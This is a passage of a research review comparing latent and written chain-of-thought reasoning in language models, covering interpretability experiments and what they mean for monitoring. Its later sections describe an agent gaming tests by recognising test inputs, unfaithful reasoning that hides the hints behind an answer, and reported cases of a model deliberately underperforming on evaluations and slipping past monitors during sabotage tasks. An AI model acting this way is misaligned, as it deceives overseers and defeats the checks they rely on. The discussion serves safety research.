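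Predicting written tokens does not by itself prevent superposition. Some of the small models were trained on complete written solutions and then on latent steps, and they still assigned probability to several neighbours. However, they were trained on far less text than GPT-2, so training on much more text might still prevent superposition.

The effect of the curriculum is harder to separate from that of pretraining, because the two groups of models were trained differently. A small model has to name the next node after each added latent step, which directly rewards it for moving along the graph one node at a time. In the fine-tuned models, the latent steps only have to help predict whatever text remains. The small models also use a vocabulary of only 40 symbols, which should make it easier to store several node names in one vector.

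*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* offers some evidence that the curriculum matters even in a pretrained model. With the disturbed curriculum, GPT-2's latent vectors changed much more from step to step, and removing them lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 91.8%. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and the Llama model trained the same way had no drop. Changing the order of the stages therefore produced far less dependence on the latent vectors than the small models had.

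A model that can read the question while answering can bypass its latent steps. Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck-latent model couldn't read the question while answering, and it showed the clearest search. But the small Coconut models could, and the shallow ones still relied on their latent steps. Access to the question therefore doesn't explain why some models bypass these steps and others don't.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues treat the width of the vectors as the most important factor. In two-layer models, accuracy rose from 67.1% with 128 entries per vector to 96.7% with 768. Models with 64 entries or fewer never reached 70%, even with 12 layers, and gained almost nothing from their latent steps. This fits the theory that a vector needs enough entries to keep the names of many nodes distinct. However, GPT-2 Small's vectors also have 768 entries, so width can't explain why it behaves differently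 from a small model of the same width.

The researchers also compared models of about 15 million parameters, making them narrower as they added layers. Accuracy fell from 96.0% with two layers to 72.4% with twelve. They attribute the drop to the narrower vectors, but their other results suggest that the added depth caused it.

| Layers | Narrower model: entries | Narrower model: accuracy (%) | Accuracy with 768 entries (%) |
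|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 96.9 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 71.7 |

With 12 layers, more than doubling the width made no difference. Both deep models did worse than the shallow ones, probably because they were harder to train. Width seems to matter up to a point, after which adding layers has a larger effect.

Depth also fits the disagreement between the two groups better than width does. A model with two or four layers has little room to follow a route of up to six arrows while reading the question, so it has to continue the search in its latent steps. A 12-layer model has more room, and pretraining may help it use those layers. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the 12-layer models trained from scratch averaged only 54.4% accuracy without latent steps, compared with 99.0% for the fine-tuned GPT-2. But Cheng and Zhang's backbone has only four layers,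 and a deeper version of their full-latent model might learn to answer without the recurrent search.

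## Written and latent steps on arithmetic and sequential tasks

Fine-tuned Coconut and CODI models can solve ProsQA without their latent steps, but most lose accuracy on arithmetic when researchers remove them. A correct arithmetic solution also passes through particular numbers, which researchers can look for. The simplest case is polynomial iteration, which researchers have studied in both written and latent form.

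### Following one number through a CODI model

In polynomial iteration, the model reads a list of numbers and keeps a running value called the state. The first state is the first number. After that,

s(t) = s(t−1) · x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

where x(t) is the t-th number in the list and "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. For the list 7, 3, 4, the first state is 7. The second is 7×3+1 = 22, and the third is 22×4+1 = 89, which leaves 39. The list takes two updates, or hops.

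The task comes from *Iteration Head*, a 2024 study of chain of thought by Cabannes and colleagues. Suppose a model has written 7 and 22 and now has to write 39. An attention head can fetch 4, the number in the list for the current step, and the MLP can combine it with the latest input, 22. The model can then repeat the operation with the next number in the list. Cabannes and colleagues called the attention heads that do this iteration heads. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) describes the written text as an external memory that carries each result to the next step.

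Liang and Pan trained small CODI models on the same task to see whether latent steps work in a similar way. Their standard model has three layers, two attention heads per layer and six latent steps. In its written mode, it writes 7 and 22, then a special answer token, then 39. In its latent mode, the six latent steps replace the written states. As usual with CODI, training makes the two modes' vectors more similar at the answer token.

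The logit lens showed 22 at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. The probes couldn't recover the last number, 4, at any latent step, but they recovered it about 85% of the time at the answer token, where several attention heads attended directly to the 4 in the question. So the model seems to carry 22 through the latent steps, retrieve the 4 separately, and combine them only when it answers.

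Activation patching supports this account. Liang and Pan doubled one number in the list, then copied vectors from the original run into the altered one. Doubling the 3 changes the answer from 39 to 23. Copying the vector after the second layer at the token that opens the latent phase always restored 39. Copying the first latent vector restored it about 80% of the time and the second up to about 70%, while later ones had no effect. Doubling the 4 changes the answer to 27. Copying latent vectors then never restored 39, but copying the answer token's vector after the second layer always did.

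Two more tests help locate the number. In one, Liang and Pan let the answer token attend to only one position in the latent phase. In the other, they paired lists that end in the same number but have different states before it, such as 7, 3, 4 and 5, 2, 4. The second list has the states 5, 11 and 45. They copied one vector from the run on the second list into the run on the first and counted how often the model gave the second list's answer.

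| Position | Accuracy when the answer token can read only this position (%) | Answers that switch after a swap here (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening token | 4.9 | 90.1 |
| Latent step 1 | 87 | 80.1 |
| Latent step 2 | 97 | 71.5 |
| Latent step 5 | 47 | 0.5 |
| Latent step 6 | 28 | 0 |
| Closing token | 4 | 0 |

Swapping the vector at the opening token changes nearly every answer, even though the answer token can't get the number directly from there. The model probably works out 22 as it finishes reading the list, passes it into the early latent steps, and reads it from them when it answers. If so, the latent steps mainly hold a result the model computed before the first one. At the sixth step, 22 can still be decoded, but swapping the vector never changes the answer, so decoding a value from a step isn't enough to show that the model uses it there.

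### What happens on longer lists

Adding a 2 to the end of the list gives three hops, with intermediate states 22 and 39 and the answer 29. In most of the models Liang and Pan trained, 22 was readable early in the latent phase and 39 near its end, the same order in which a chain-of-thought model would write them. In some models, only 39 was readable.

With four or more hops, only the last state before the answer is reliably readable, though sometimes the one before it is too. On seven-hop lists, for example, the sixth state appeared early in the latent phase and the seventh later, but the others did not appear. The last number in the list still went straight to the answer token. Liang and Pan found the same pattern with up to 31 hops.

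A shortage of latent steps doesn't seem to be the main reason the earlier states are missing. On 31-hop lists, Liang and Pan varied the number of latent steps from 1 to 20, layers from 2 to 7, and heads per layer from 2 to 8. None of these changes reliably restored those states.

Their explanation is that the model often doesn't need those states. With modulus 50, multiplying by 4 sends both 22 and 47 to the same place, because 47×4+1 = 189, which also leaves 39. After that update, it no longer matters which of the two the earlier numbers produced. In general, multiplying by x merges d states into one, where

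d = gcd(x, m)

and gcd is the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus m. The most extreme multiplier, 25, leaves only two possible states. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge states and 20 do not. The chance that the last three updates all keep every state distinct is (20/49)³, or about 7%. A model can therefore often get by with the last few numbers and a rough summary of the rest.

A prime modulus removes this help. If the modulus is 41, no multiplier from 1 to 40 shares a factor with it, so no update merges states and every number in the list still affects the answer. Under prime moduli, CODI's accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate state was no longer readable.

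The split between prime and composite moduli is only part of the pattern. If all the earlier states are equally likely, an update that merges d states into one erases log₂(d) bits. The table compares the average number of bits erased over all multipliers, calculated from the formula for d, with the accuracies Liang and Pan measured on lists of up to 32 numbers.

| Modulus | Bits erased per update | Direct (%) | CODI (%) | Written (%) |
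|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.38 | 45.6 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 42 | 1.33 | 35.7 | 66.4 | 100.0 |
| 45 | 1.07 | 39.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 100.0 |
| 44 | 0.96 | 18.4 | 34.2 | 97.3 |
| 46 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 16.7 | 93.6 |
| 49 | 0.35 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| 41 | 0 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 100.0 |
| 43 | 0 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 28.7 |
| 47 | 0 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 90.9 |

CODI's accuracy quite closely follows how much information is erased. Modulus 49 is composite, but only multiples of 7 merge any states, and CODI does little better there than with a prime. Written reasoning is nearly perfect at almost every modulus, apart from an unexplained drop at 43. It records each state, so it doesn't need the earlier ones to become irrelevant.

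Liang and Pan built a second task to check that the effect wasn't specific to multiplication. It uses eight fixed lookup tables, each of which maps 50 states to new states. The model starts from one state and applies a given sequence of tables. Some tables keep all 50 states distinct and others merge them, so they could control how much information each step erased. CODI models formed every intermediate state on problems with two to four steps. On problems with seven and nine steps, only the last intermediate state was readable when some of the tables merged states, and none was readable when no table did.

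At five steps, with only merging tables, the CODI model went through all the intermediate states. With a mix of merging and other tables, it kept only the late states, and with no merging tables, the trace of these states disappeared. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't determine when a CODI model stops working step by step.

This second task also reveals a gap in the explanation. With modulus 41, the latent trace was unreliable even on two-hop lists, where there is little history to remember. But with lookup tables that merge no states, models managed up to four steps, so forgetting can't account for both results. Multiplication modulo 41 has 1,640 combinations of state and multiplier to learn, whereas eight tables of 50 states have only 400 entries, so part of the difficulty with primes may be learning a single update.

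### Where the written loop and the latent steps agree

The two mechanisms are most alike in the last update. When a chain-of-thought model reaches the answer token, it has written 22 and has to fetch the 4. CODI's latent mode also fetches the 4 at that point, but gets 22 from its latent vectors. The similarity may come from training, since both modes share one set of weights and both have to produce 39 right after the answer token.

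Liang and Pan removed parts of the training to see which ones matter. Without the loss that matches the two modes' vectors, the model still formed the last intermediate state and still sent the last number straight to the answer. When they also stopped training it to write out solutions, that state disappeared from the latent steps. Learning to write the states seems to affect what the latent steps contain, even without the matching loss.

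The two mechanisms differ before the last update. An iteration head applies the same operation once for each number, and every result becomes a token. CODI seems to finish the first update of a two-hop list before its latent steps begin, and on longer lists most of the states never become readable. Liang and Pan found no sign that one latent step performs one update.

A three-layer model trained to answer directly, from final answers alone, came closer to the written sequence in one respect. On five-hop lists, each state was readable at the position of the next number, so 22 would be readable at the 4. The pattern was fragile, though, and almost absent in a five-layer version. Three layers also leave little room for five updates in a row, so the direct model may have benefited from merged states as well.

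The models in these comparisons differ in more than reasoning style. Cabannes and colleagues found iteration heads in models trained separately from CODI. A chain-of-thought model also makes one pass through its layers for every state and learns from every state it writes, while CODI's latent mode makes six passes and learns mainly from the answer. Liang and Pan analysed only the latent mode, although CODI's written mode uses the same weights. If the written mode contains an iteration head, a researcher could disable that head and see whether the latent mode also loses its last update.

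### Intermediate results in word problems

Word problems are less tidy, but their latent steps also contain intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on an earlier experiment with a CODI model based on a one-billion-parameter Llama. In that experiment, the third of the model's six latent vectors regularly held the first intermediate result of a three-step problem, and the fifth held the second. In Carmen's problem, 30 would be in the third vector and 40 in the fifth. The model would compute 70 only when it answered, as it did with the last update of a number list.

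That experiment also tested whether the model used these numbers. The researchers replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate value and fell if they had different ones. Neither kind of average had an effect at the other latent steps. Giving the fifth vector a new value also made the model more likely to produce the answer implied by that value. This is good causal evidence that the model used the numbers, although the problems came from only 20 templates and all had the same number of steps.

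Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions in a much wider range of problems. GSM8k-Aug supplies one written solution for each problem, and a companion dataset adds alternatives, which gives a median of five. Their search works backward:

1. Apply the logit lens to each latent vector and keep the ten highest-ranked tokens.
2. Turn the written solution into a graph, with arrows from the numbers in each equation to its result.
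3. Check that the final answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position.
4. Go back through the latent steps from last to first, looking for the numbers that the final equation uses.
5. Whenever one turns up, look for the numbers that produced it at earlier steps.
6. Count the solution as found if every part of the graph has a place.

When the Coconut model worked on Carmen's problem, both the inputs and the results were readable. The numbers 3 and 10 ranked just below the top immediately before 30 ranked first, and 5 and 8 ranked just below the top immediately before 40 ranked first.

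For the Coconut model based on GPT-2, the search found the standard solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Allowing alternative solutions raised this to 65%. The figure reached 93% when the search could also take numbers from the question instead of finding them in the latent vectors.

The other three models depended on that allowance much more. The search found a solution in 65% to 71% of correct answers with it, but in only 8% to 17% without it. These models mostly encode results such as 30 and 40 and leave out inputs such as 10 and 3. They don't need to encode the inputs, because the question is still in the cache and they can look those numbers up. A "recovered solution" is therefore often just a set of intermediate results in a plausible order.

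For comparison, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five random solutions from other problems of the same length. They found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so an arbitrary solution rarely fits the top-ten lists. A harder comparison would use wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers, since solutions to other problems usually involve different numbers.

The search succeeded less often on long problems. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, it found 99% of two-step solutions but 38% of five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, the figures were 85% and 20%. Some decline is inevitable, because the search must find four intermediate results in a five-step solution and only one in a two-step solution. But if each result were as easy to find in long problems as in short ones, and the chances were independent, the five-step rates would still be about 96% and 52%. The much steeper actual drop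 resembles the loss of early states in polynomial iteration, although the word problems also vary in wording and in the size of their numbers.

Some solutions that seemed to be missing from the latent steps were there in a different form. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The written solution adds Bo's 40 and Monic's 36 to get 76, then adds Rani's 46. The Coconut model's latent steps contained 36 and 46 but not 76, so it probably added all three numbers at once. It reached the right answer, 122, in one fewer step.

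When the model answered wrongly, the search also found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. One problem asks how much money Bailey had at first if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The latent steps contained 40, but the model answered 140, as if she had been losing $5 a week. The right answer, 60, was also among the top-ranked tokens, but lower down.

### Finding a solution without knowing it in advance

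The backward search needs a known solution, so it may miss other ways of solving a problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore designed a second method, which works forward and tests each step by changing the question:

1. At each latent step, take the highest-ranked whole number and assume that it is a result.
2. List the ways to produce it by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three available numbers. These can come from the question, from earlier results or from the top ten tokens at an earlier position.
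3. Choose one of these calculations and change a number in the question that it depends on. Run the model again and check whether the top-ranked number changes as the calculation predicts.
4. Make three such changes. If too few predictions are right, try another calculation.
5. Start from the final answer and link the accepted steps backward into a solution.

In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and his friend Izzy has 5 fewer. The number 17 ranked first at one latent step. It could have come from 22−5 or from 5+22−10, since the question contains 22, 5 and 10. When the researchers changed the question three times, 22−5 predicted the new number every time and 5+22−10 only once. The same method then identified 22+17 = 39 and 10×39 = 390.

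Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this test on 460 problems in which every number was a single token and no number appeared twice. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, 93% of correct answers had a verified solution when at least one of three predictions had to be right at each step, 84% when two had to be right and 67% when all three did. Requiring only one is lenient, because the wrong calculation for Ali's medals would also have passed. Wrong answers had verified solutions much less often, by up to 62 percentage points.

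The share of verified solutions was similar for GPT-2 and the larger Llama when they were trained with CODI, but up to 49 percentage points lower for Llama with Coconut. The Coconut-trained Llama may skip more steps or store them in a form that the logit lens can't read.

This test is more informative than decoding alone because it shows that the number in a latent vector changes with the question as a particular calculation predicts. But as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, neither method shows that the model uses that number to answer.

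### The same numbers in models without latent feedback

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* gives a reason for that caution. The study compared Coconut and CODI with matched controls on arithmetic, again using models based on GPT-2. It recorded how often the top-ranked token at a thinking position matched an intermediate result from the written solution. Matches were more frequent in the pause-token control than in CODI, even though the control has no feedback.

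The order of the numbers also matched the written solutions poorly. If each latent step performed one written step, each should contain the result of the written step at the same position, but this agreement fell sharply at later steps in every model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a claim by Sayam Goyal and colleagues that CODI alternates between storing numbers at one latent step and calculating with them at the next. The controls also alternated, to varying degrees, so CODI's training method isn't needed for this pattern.

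A pause-token model could compute 30 and 40 in parallel and store them at different pause positions, so finding both numbers in a CODI model doesn't show that feedback produced them.

Removing the thinking positions separates these models more clearly.

| Model based on GPT-2 | Accuracy on arithmetic (%) | After removing the thinking positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |
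| Pause control | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with disturbed curriculum | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut loses 28 points and CODI loses 16, while the pause control loses only 5. The pause control contains readable results but depends on them far less. Patching supports this. In Coconut and CODI, copying all the latent positions from the original run into a run on a different problem restored more of the original output than copying any other part. In the pause control, this worked only in the later layers.

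Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a similar dependence by replacing each latent vector with its average over many problems, which keeps the latent phase but erases information specific to the question. Accuracy on arithmetic fell by 25 to 32 points in three models and by 6 points in the Llama version of Coconut, while accuracy on the logic puzzles hardly changed.

Only the disturbed-curriculum model did better without its latent steps. Its training sometimes returned to the stage where the model writes the whole solution without latent steps, so removing them may have prompted it to write out its reasoning again. Without them it scored 39.1%, close to the 41.9% that an ordinary chain-of-thought model scored in the same study. If this is right, a removal test can change a model's reasoning style as well as take away its latent computation.

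### How influence spreads from step to step

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* examines which steps affect which others. Its first experiment set one latent vector at a time to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. On arithmetic, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers in several models, depending on the step. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and models with stronger backbones were less sensitive.

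To trace influence between steps, the researchers zeroed the vector at step t and measured how much this changed the model's prediction of the right answer at a later step s:

W(t, s) = average of KL(original prediction at s ‖ prediction at s after zeroing t)

They did the same for chain-of-thought models, dividing each written solution into up to six steps and using the vector at the last token of each step.

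In written solutions, the steps behaved almost like a chain, with each step mainly affecting the next. In the latent models, influence often skipped steps, and more of it went to late steps. Coconut often had a strong direct link from an early step to the last one. CODI had fewer such links and varied more between backbones.

The solutions to these problems are not always chains, so an influence graph that isn't a chain doesn't show that a latent model has abandoned the written procedure. In Carmen's problem, 30 and 40 are both used to compute 70, so a model that followed the arithmetic exactly would have a link from the first result to the third that skips the second. The chain in the written models may partly be a product of writing in text, where each phrase strongly affects the wording of the next. Comparing the influence graph for each problem with the structure of its solution would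 show which kind of model follows the arithmetic more closely. The published graphs can't be used for this comparison because they average over many problems and keep only the strongest link out of each step.

The interventions also remove different amounts of a step. Zeroing a latent vector removes the whole step, while zeroing the last vector of a written step leaves the vectors at its other tokens in place. This could make written steps seem to have less influence at a distance than they do.

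The same study looked for competing answers in the latent steps, using yes-or-no questions that the model answered differently when sampled repeatedly. At each step, it measured the smaller of the probabilities for "yes" and "no", which is high only if both answers are still possible. When the two answers were scored in the model's normal format, one dominated from the start. When a separate prompt was used to read the latent vectors, both answers kept some support until the last step, where the smaller probability dropped. A model may therefore lean towards one answer early while its vectors still contain information about the other, but the result depends heavily on how the vectors are read.

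### How closely latent steps follow written ones

Accuracy comparisons are fairest with models that can reason in either written or latent steps using the same weights. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models of this kind gave the following results on arithmetic.

| Model | Direct (%) | Latent (%) | Written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 |
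| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 |

Written steps do better in every row, by as much as 29 points. Latent steps clearly beat direct answering only in the GPT-2 version of CODI. The earlier experiment that located intermediate results in the third and fifth vectors used a similar Llama model, which scored 36.7% when answering directly, 41.6% with latent steps and 42.1% with written steps. The benefit of latent steps evidently varies a lot between training runs.

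These figures also change how to interpret the removal tests. Coconut's accuracy collapses without latent steps if the model has never learned to answer without them. When it is also trained to answer directly, the latent steps add almost nothing. The collapse therefore shows that the ordinary Coconut model depends on its latent steps, but not that they let it do a calculation it couldn't do otherwise.

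There is strong evidence that latent models often produce the same intermediate results as written solutions on problems with two or three steps. There is also causal evidence that CODI uses some of these results. It is much less clear that latent models reach them by the same procedure. They seem to compute some results while reading the question, they can merge steps that a written solution keeps separate, and they lose the early results as problems get longer. The resemblance may also be specific to methods that learn from written solutions, such as Coconut and CODI.

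None of these studies copied activations between the two modes of a single model, which would test the procedure more directly. A researcher could let the model write "10×3=30", save its activations at the 30, and insert them at the latent step that normally holds the first result. If changing the written 30 to 60 before copying made the latent mode answer 100 instead of 70, both modes would be using the number in the same way.

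## What convergence or divergence would mean for reading a model's reasoning

AI companies read their models' written reasoning to check for misbehaviour. Whether anyone could do the same for the reasoning a latent model doesn't write out depends on whether that model computes the steps a chain-of-thought model writes, and on the separate question of whether the chain-of-thought model computes those steps itself. Researchers call a written chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

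A written chain of thought can match one model's computation without matching the other's. Suppose a latent model solves Carmen's problem by computing 30, 40 and 70 in its latent steps, while a chain-of-thought model works out 70 as it reads the question and then writes the three equations anyway. The equations would describe the latent model's computation better than that of the model that wrote them.

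On the number lists, by contrast, direct answering nearly always failed with a prime modulus such as 41, so the chain-of-thought model almost certainly needed the states it wrote. CODI had no readable states on the same lists, so the written chains could not be used to interpret its latent steps.

### Whether a model uses the steps it writes

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) tested faithfulness on three-digit addition with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 511, then 541, then 546. The researchers changed one number in the text, such as 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match. Averaged over the steps, the next result matched the change 39.3% of the time. Even at the end, where the model only has to copy the sum it has just written, it copied the altered sum about half the time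 and otherwise gave the original answer.

This suggests the model often has another source for the answer, but the experiment may have caused some of that. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue after the change, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 cases they labelled by hand. In two cases it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the other 14 it still reached the right answer, either by adding an unnecessary step that absorbed the error or by ignoring what it had written.

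The researchers then altered the model's activations instead of its text. Changes in layers 5 to 19 mostly led to the altered result, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original in place. They attribute this to the early layers detecting an inconsistency, after which the model draws on other information. A step that the model normally relies on could therefore look unnecessary when someone alters it. The same problem could affect a transplant from written to latent reasoning. If changing Carmen's 30 to 60 had no effect on the latent mode's answer, the model might have recovered 30 from the question.

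Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. But an omission doesn't make the whole chain unfaithful. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

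### What a monitor could do in each case

A company might have a coding agent that repairs programs until they pass a set of tests. It wants to know when the agent cheats by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results. One version of the agent writes out its reasoning, and another with the same backbone reasons in latent steps.

If the two versions run the same algorithm and encode it similarly, an explanation found in one carries over to the other. The company could train a linear probe on the written version, using cases where the text contains a plan to cheat, and run the same probe on the latent vectors. It would still have to check the probe against runs of the latent version in which the finished code shows whether the agent cheated. The closest known match is between Soft Thinking and ordinary written reasoning, but Soft Thinking barely changes the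 model's input, so it is an easy case.

If the algorithm is the same but the encoding differs, the probe could miss a plan that the latent version has. The company would need a translation, and the written reasoning could supply labels for it:

1. Run both versions on the same repair jobs.
2. Label each written step by what it does, such as "find the faulty line" or "return the expected result".
3. Train a small network to predict these labels from the latent vectors.
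4. Test it on new jobs.
5. Change a latent vector so that its predicted label changes, and check whether the agent's code changes accordingly.

Decoding short arithmetic solutions, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did, is a simple form of this translation. But the labels come from the written reasoning, so they are wrong wherever that reasoning is unfaithful. If the written version mentioned its cheating in only a quarter of cases, as Claude did with hints, three quarters of the cheating would be labeled as innocent. A translator trained on these labels would describe those plans as honest repairs, and it would look accurate on any test that used the same labels. An unfaithful chain of thought can therefore cause us to misread a latent model even when the two models share an algorithm.

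If the algorithms differ, a chain-of-thought model's written reasoning doesn't show how a latent model reasons. When fixing a bug, the chain-of-thought model might trace the error through the program, while the latent model writes code to match the expected test outputs. On easy bugs, both could submit the same fix. An auditor who asked the chain-of-thought model to explain the latent model's fix would then get a sensible explanation that doesn't describe what the latent model did. The latent model needs its own analysis, which could start with its behaviour. For example, an auditor could change the expected result of one test to something wrong and see whether the latent model's code produces it.

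Two models can make similar updates at one step of a task and different ones at another. In Liang and Pan's experiments, CODI's last update resembled the one in written reasoning, but its earlier updates mostly did not. Someone who checked a monitor only at the last step would have false confidence in it at the earlier steps.

Convergence would not be reassuring if both models had learned the same shortcut. Cheng and Zhang's direct and pause-token models, for example, both favoured the candidate with fewer incoming arrows. An accurate explanation of one model might well apply to the other, but the method it described would still be bad. Shared shortcuts also make agreement between models less informative. If two agents each miss 10% of bugs independently, both miss the same bug 1% of the time. If they miss bugs for the same reason, that figure can be as high as 10%, in which case comparing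 their answers catches none of the missed bugs.

### Whether the text is the right thing to study

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers have been looking in the wrong place. This single-author position paper sets out three hypotheses about what produces the gains from step-by-step reasoning:

- **H1:** the path of the model's hidden states, which the text reports only in part.
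- **H2:** the written text itself.
- **H0:** extra sequential computation, whatever form it takes.

Wang favours H1, the hypothesis that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states, as a default. Chains of thought often omit what drove the answer, which is evidence against H2, the hypothesis that reasoning happens mainly in the written steps. Hidden states can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant reasoning, and adjusting a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written steps. H0, the hypothesis that the gains come mainly from extra computation, explains why more computation helps, but not why those particular features matter.

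Wang also compared the three hypotheses experimentally, using the best method for each at equal compute. Each hypothesis had its own family of methods: changes to the text, changes to hidden states, and extra sampling or search. The table gives the results on existing datasets.

| Task | Best family | Lead over the runner-up (points) |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K-Platinum) | Hidden states | 1.9 |
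| Multi-document questions with a required written plan (HotpotQA) | Text | 2.3 |
| Competition-style mathematics (MATH) | Extra computation | 3.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On the arithmetic problems, corrupting the important hidden states and keeping the text did 4.9 points more damage than corrupting the text and keeping those states. On HotpotQA, corrupting the text did 1.9 points more damage.

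The best reply is that a chain-of-thought model's hidden states depend on the text. After the model writes 30, its later vectors contain 30 partly because it read that token back in. The experiment corrupts the text but keeps those vectors, so it also keeps what the text contributed to them. It shows where the information is at that moment, but the model may have needed to write the information down to get it there.

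The exceptions also matter more for monitoring than the default does. The model in the HotpotQA test depended on its written plan because Wang's set-up required one. Developers could likewise design systems whose actions have to follow from a plan that people can read. Wang accepts that text becomes important again in such systems.

Some of the evidence for H1 has weakened too. Wang cites Coconut's success at search as a sign that latent reasoning works, but the matched controls on ProsQA showed that most of that advantage came from training. Coconut's lead over pause tokens on arithmetic doesn't rule out H0 either, because latent steps also add sequential computation.

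None of the three hypotheses settles whether models with different reasoning styles learn the same algorithm. If H1 is right, a chain-of-thought model and a latent model both reason through hidden states, but they could still use different algorithms.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

A chain of thought that leaves out much of the computation, and so is not fully faithful, can still be useful for monitoring if it reveals a plan to cheat. Korbak and colleagues argue that models that think in human language give overseers a rare chance to look for intent to misbehave. They accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other methods. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile, so developers should consider how their design decisions affect it.

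The argument is strongest for long tasks. In a standard transformer, a plan that needs many dependent steps has to pass through the text, though one simple enough to form in one forward pass need not appear there. In support, Wang cites a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that written reasoning was most useful to monitors when the harmful behaviour required step-by-step computation.

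OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

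OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. So Astra seems better behaved but harder to check, and some of the evidence that it behaves better comes from monitoring.

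OpenAI's standard tests also found a decline in monitorability. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, which defines monitorability as how far the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". A model could score lower on this measure because it does more computation without writing it out, or because it describes the same computation in less incriminating terms. Only the first change would make it more like a latent reasoning model.

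OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) separately measures how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control one. Models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

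In some of the tests, models with greater control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, according to Inc. Russia. The same article mentions earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

Seeing a model's chain of thought can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also doesn't explain the increase, but one possibility is that the written reasoning made the violations look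 justified.

OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The institute also warns that related models may share blind spots, the same problem that a shared shortcut creates. Exame also mentions research in which written reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

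Results from tests of monitors may not carry over to real use either. In one evaluation, the share of attempts in which OpenAI's models wrote that they suspected a test ranged from 57% to 83.7%, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, the company's coding tool, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%.

### Latent computation in a deployed model

OpenAI's Astra may be the first leading commercial model to do part of its reasoning in a loop. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) describes a report by The Information that part of the model reuses its layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Some experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

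A looped model can still write out its reasoning instead of replacing it with latent steps. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent…*, Arike (2026) explains that in the kind of design The Information described, the model passes no extra hidden state from one position to the next. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI still monitors it. Raschka describes a smaller looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice and so behaves much like a 44-layer model.

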